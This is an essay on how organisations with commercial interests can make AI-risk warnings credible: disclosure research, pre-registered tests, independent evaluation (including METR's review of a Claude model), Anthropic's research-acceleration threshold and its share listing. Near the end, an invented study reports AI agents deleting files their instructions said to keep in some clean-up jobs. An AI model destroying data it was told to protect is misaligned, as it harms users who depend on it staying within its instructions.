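|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the interest | Some trust, and awkward questions | That the organisation admits the interest; nothing about the danger | Wording so vague that it covers every possibility |
| 2. Narrow the claim | Headlines | That there is something definite to test | A precise report under a sweeping headline |
| 3. Fix the test in advance | The freedom to reinterpret the result | That the organisation didn't choose the test to fit the result | A bar that it knows it has already passed |
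| 4. Publish failures and false alarms | A weaker story, and material for critics and lawyers | How often the alarm is wrong | Admitting only the harmless failures |
| 5. Let others test it | Money, time and some secrecy | That the result doesn't depend on the organisation's own staff | A tester who sees only the organisation's own figures |
| 6. Keep sales staff away | Slower and duller publicity | That nobody on commission chose the numbers | Researchers whose bonuses depend on sales |
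| 7. Report later whether it held | Possible embarrassment | Whether the claim was right and, after several claims, whether the speaker is reliable | Generous marking of its own forecast |

### State the interest

The organisation should say what it sells, who paid for the work and what it gains if people believe the warning. Readers need to know this, but disclosure alone may leave them worse off.

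The best-known evidence comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), in which 147 students guessed the value of six jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers could examine the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one group with this conflict of interest, the estimator saw a note disclosing it in large bold type under the suggestion.

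The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full results:

| Average per jar | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

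Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimator knew about the conflict of interest. Their suggestions were $4 higher, but estimators discounted them by only about $2.50 more, an increase small enough to be chance. The typical guess was therefore further from the truth than when the conflict was hidden. The average guess was almost exactly right only because guesses that were much too high balanced others that were much too low.

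Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, or they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. A company that writes "we sell protection against this threat" at the top of a report could react either way when writing the rest.

A flaw in the coin experiment was that students tended to undervalue the jars even without a conflict, so inflated advice sometimes moved estimators closer to the true value. A second experiment, with 261 people, used the sale prices of four houses near the campus, which participants could judge better. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those who had to disclose the conflict in their own handwriting $255,000. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly,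 but disclosure had again made the advice worse.

Later work qualifies the result without overturning it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, traced the harm to listeners who don't discount enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. In other experiments, disclosure helped. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt those results apply outside the laboratory, because disclosure worked best when the experimenters made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying. Readers of an AI company's public warning get no such clue, because the company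 usually believes what it says.

Vague disclosures may do nothing. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States and gave them suggested answers that were 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone who "may have been trying" to influence them one way or another, while others were told which way. Neither warning significantly changed how much the suggestions influenced their answers.

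The estimators struggled because they knew about the incentive but not how many dollars to subtract for it. An organisation can help its readers by putting a figure from someone without the same interest next to its own. It can also disclose who paid and who controlled the text. METR (2026) disclosed both in a note on its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, stating that the agreement was unpaid and that Anthropic had been able to review and edit METR's draft.

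### Narrow the claim

A testable warning specifies the system, the task, the conditions, the harm and a point of comparison. "AI agents are out of control" includes none of these details, while "This agent deleted files it should have kept in 3% of clean-up jobs" includes most of them.

"AI has doubled our research" in a press release could mean that researchers are twice as productive or that progress is twice as fast. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) distinguishes the two, because twice the effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. It defines "double the rate of progress" as making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. If normal progress multiplies the effective resources behind a model by 9 each year, through more computing power and better algorithms, two normal years would multiply them by 81. Doubling the rate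 therefore means multiplying them by 81 in one year, not by 18.

Narrow wording can also mislead. Anthropic's August statement that AI had not yet sped up its work "by a factor of 2" was precise but omitted that the estimate was just under two. A careful writer gives the estimate and its range, and checks that the headline makes the same claim as the report.

### Fix the test in advance

An organisation that warns of a danger should publish its test and the passing mark before it sees the results, and say what result would make it withdraw the warning. If it decides afterwards what counts as confirmation, it can always find some. Anthropic did part of this with its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

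Under the July version of the policy, Anthropic meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it sees or expects progress at double the baseline rate, automated research could plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. The baseline is the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, or the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher.

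On November 10, 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how the wording changed in successive versions of the S-1:

- On October 26 Anthropic wrote that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and that it might notice a large acceleration only afterwards.
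- On November 2 it added that this had already happened in the past. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On November 10 it removed the sentence about current models and said that it had now met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and by what it expected of models still to come.

The day before the last of these, the company had reported in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, since the system card is about a single model and the later statement is about where the research is heading.

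It makes sense to let the expectation of a doubling count, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, and a company that waits for proof may act too late. Anthropic also did not invent this rule for the share sale, since it was in the policy by July 8. However, Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and July, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists this threshold among the parts that had changed since the previous report. The July version was still in force on December 2, so Anthropic had not changed the threshold again after declaring that it had met it.

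The statement is hard to read as either a sales pitch or a sacrifice, because fast progress attracts investors, while talk of an AI that speeds up its own development may attract regulators. Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It eventually sold more shares at a higher price, but that does not show whether the statement helped. Securities law also gave Anthropic's lawyers a strong reason to disclose the conclusion once the company had reached it.

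Meeting the threshold didn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The company plans to keep logs of all critical AI development, attempt ambitious security projects, test its models' behaviour more systematically and publish its findings for outside review. It says the goals in its safety roadmap are public but "not hard commitments". Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the older policy included a commitment to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that people had too easily come to see it as binding. Either way, declaring that a threshold has been met is a stronger signal of belief when it commits the company to a real sacrifice.

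An outsider can't check the forecast yet. Anthropic doesn't say which future models it has in mind, how much faster it expects progress to be, or when. METR saw some of the company's forecasts, but Anthropic redacted them. METR's researchers can't settle the matter with past data either. Zinner reports that most of the people involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July, although METR considered it plausible that it had.

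To make the declaration checkable, Anthropic would need to publish:

- the models and benchmarks that the forecast covers
- the baseline rate and the expected rate, with a range for each
- the share of the increase that it attributes to AI, and how it worked this out
- a date, and a result that would show the forecast was wrong

Based on the policy's own example, such a forecast might be that effective resources will grow 81-fold by November 2027, compared with 9-fold at the baseline. Readers could get a first indication after six months, when steady growth would give 9-fold at the faster rate and 3-fold at the baseline. A result near 3-fold would be strong evidence against the forecast, while 5- or 6-fold would be inconclusive.

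If Anthropic objects that these numbers would help its competitors, it could publish only hashes of its forecasts, as it did with some of its Claude Mythos findings, and reveal the documents after a year, when rivals would gain less from them. A dishonest company could publish hashes of five different forecasts and reveal only the best one, so Anthropic should publish a single hash and also give the hashed document to an outside evaluator.

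### Publish the failures and let others test

A warning is much more useful if readers know how often the same method gives a false alarm. The organisation should count the dangers that turned out not to exist, the dangers it missed, and the tests that found no danger. Companies tend to leave out the last group because a test that finds nothing makes a poor story. But if a company runs 20 tests for dangers that don't exist, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm to publish.

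Chakravorti points out that Anthropic's S-1 lists the company's frankness about AI's dangers as a business risk, because people who sue Anthropic could quote its public statements. A company in that position has reason to admit only failures that nobody could sue over. Publishing a complete count of failures, including those it can't yet describe, makes it harder to pick and choose. Anthropic did roughly this with its totals for the flaws that Claude found, although the company published the share of false alarms only after critics had asked for it.

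The organisation should then let someone else repeat the test. It should choose the tester before it knows the result, pay a fixed fee in advance and give up any right to block publication. Ideally it wouldn't choose the tester at all, as the case of the pollution auditors in Gujarat shows. Whatever the terms, it should say what the tester did, because "independently evaluated" can describe very different amounts of checking.

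For its work on Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. It also ran a few tests during ten business days of access to the model. METR disclosed all this. A company wanting to mislead people could have reported only that an independent evaluator had assessed its model, and many readers would have assumed that the evaluator had run all the tests itself.

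### Keep sales staff away from the claim

People who earn commission on sales driven by alarm should not choose what to test, see the results early, write the headline or influence the researchers' pay. Wall Street analysts had a similar conflict of interest. Cain recounts that Enron, the energy company, paid investment banks $323 million in underwriting fees between 1986 and 2001. Of the 16 analysts who followed Enron, 11 still recommended buying its shares less than a month before it filed for bankruptcy in 2001. In 2003 US regulators made ten large investment firms separate their analysts from their bankers and stop the bankers from influencing analysts' pay.

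AI companies would find full separation harder. Researchers at a frontier lab often own shares in it, so they gain from its success even if they never speak to the sales department. A small safety vendor may have one founder who runs both research and sales. Either kind of company can at least let its researchers veto the headline and the social media posts, where careful results are most often presented carelessly. It can also leave its product out of the warning and advertise it elsewhere.

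Readers outside the company can rarely confirm any of this. Their best evidence is a written rule that a former employee could accuse the company of breaking.

### Report whether the claim held

The warning should give a date on which the organisation will report what happened, and the report should be as easy to find as the warning. OpenAI promised to revisit its GPT-2 decision after six months, and did so in a follow-up published in August 2019. Doing so took little effort and gave readers a record to judge.

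Warnings are hard to check against later events, because people may prevent the harm by heeding them. The organisation can partly solve this by also predicting something that precautions won't change much. If it fears that criminals will use AI to break into hospital networks, it can predict how well the next models will do at breaking into a simulated one. A low score would count against the warning even if real hospitals had improved their defences.

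When a speaker gives a probability, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether they exaggerated. If an organisation gives ten unrelated dangers a 30% chance each, about three should happen. If none does, the organisation has probably been exaggerating, because honest estimates would lead to that result only about 3% of the time. Someone outside the organisation should judge the forecasts, because a forecaster who was wrong can nearly always find a sense in which the forecast came true.

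### Two collective remedies

One organisation that follows all these steps may lose attention to a louder competitor, so some remedies would apply to the whole industry.

AI companies could copy the airlines, which rarely advertise themselves as safer than their rivals. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, traces the habit to the 1930s, when airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in their advertisements because these might remind people of crashes. In the 1980s, however, Pan Am promoted its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed its Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. An aviation security expert told Gioino that the industry stopped using the word "safe" after that.

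If AI companies stopped advertising their caution, they would gain less from frightening people about everyone else's models. Gioino describes an Anthropic television advertisement that showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. Altman said he had thought it was satire. Under the airline rule, Anthropic would have had to advertise what Claude does instead.

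But the airlines kept quiet to avoid putting passengers off, and in the 1930s flying was dangerous enough that passengers might have benefited from being reminded of the risk. Today passengers don't need advertisements to find out whether an airline is safe enough to fly, because governments certify aircraft and independent investigators publish the causes of crashes. No comparable body inspects every frontier model, so if the labs agreed to stop talking about safety, the public would lose information and get nothing in return. The agreement might also break competition law. A narrower rule would keep safety comparisons out of advertisements but leave companies free to publish them in technical reports, with the evidence.

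Chakravorti proposes the opposite, making companies say more. Anthropic's S-1 lists ways AI could lose investors money, and he wants a "Public Risk Statement" beside it that covers the risks to everyone else. In it, the company would explain, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He found one mention of excessive reliance on AI in the S-1 and none of the loss of human skills. Delaware law already requires Anthropic to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, so the new document would extend an existing duty.

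Chakravorti discloses his own interest in the idea. He has built a register of 103 AI risks with Oxfam, and he suggests comparing it with the prospectus to see what the company left out. It also isn't obvious which company should report harm that comes from a whole industry. Anthropic made none of the systems in his examples, which include a Dutch resident whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor who relied too much on an algorithm, and a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic content for OpenAI's systems.

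The more serious objection is that nobody could punish a company for leaving a danger out of its Public Risk Statement. Shareholders can sue over a false or incomplete S-1, but a person who lost a job to AI has no similar claim over this statement. If lawmakers created one, company lawyers would probably pad the statement with the same cautious language that fills the risk section for investors. The statement would work better if outsiders wrote the questions and the company had to answer with figures, such as the number of serious incidents, how many it found itself and how long each lasted. An auditor could check those answers, but couldn't usefully check another 90 pages of things that might go wrong.

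### A press statement, before and after

Larkfield is an invented company that sells software to monitor AI agents. Its first draft reads:

> **AI agents are destroying company data**
>
> Nine in ten AI agents delete files they should protect, according to alarming new research from Larkfield, the leader in agent security. "Every business that uses AI is at risk," said Larkfield's chief executive. Larkfield Guard stops rogue agents before they strike. Book a demo today.

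After following the seven steps, Larkfield writes:

> **AI agents deleted a protected file in 3% of office clean-up jobs in our tests.** In October 2026 we gave ten AI agents 200 clean-up jobs each, with no extra safeguards. The instructions named files to keep. The agents deleted at least one of those files in 60 of 2,000 runs, and nine of the ten agents did so at least once. Fifty office workers did 1,000 of the same jobs and made this mistake in 10 (1%). Our software flagged 75 runs, and two researchers checked them all and excluded 15 false alarms, leaving 60. They also checked 200 random unflagged runs and found no missed deletions. Larkfield sells software that blocks such deletions, so we gain if this result worries you. We paid for the study, and two of the ten agents come from our customers. Our sales staff first saw the results today. Norcross University reran 400 of the jobs and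 found deletions in 13 (3.3%). We paid it a fixed fee in advance, and it can publish whatever it finds. Our test plan, dated September 15, and the results for every agent are on our website. We tested one kind of job and don't know how often this happens in real offices. Norcross will repeat the test on the newest versions of these agents in May 2027, and we will publish the result by June 15. If agents make the mistake in 1% of runs or fewer, we will withdraw this warning.

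Norcross University is invented too, as are all the numbers. Both drafts describe the same experiment.

| Change | What a reader can now check |
|---|---|
| A share of runs as well as of agents | How likely one job is to go wrong. "Nine in ten" counted any agent that failed even once in 200 runs |
| A human baseline | Whether agents do worse than the people they might replace |
| False alarms and missed cases | How reliable the count is. One flag in five was wrong. The 200 clean checks leave room for up to about 29 missed deletions, which would raise the rate to 4.4% |
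| Funding and customers | Whether the two customers' agents scored suspiciously well |
| A test plan with an earlier date | Whether Larkfield changed the test after seeing the results |
| An outside tester | Whether someone else gets a similar figure, and whether Norcross confirms the terms |
| A review date and a rule for withdrawal | Whether the agents still make the mistake in 2027, and whether Larkfield keeps its promise |

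Readers still have to take Larkfield's word about its sales staff. Unless Larkfield registers every plan with somebody else, they also can't rule out that it wrote plans for several kinds of office job and published only the one with the worst results.

The second draft is longer and will probably get less coverage. If Larkfield wants a stronger headline, it can say that the agents made the mistake three times as often as people did. A journalist can confirm that from the figures in the first paragraph.
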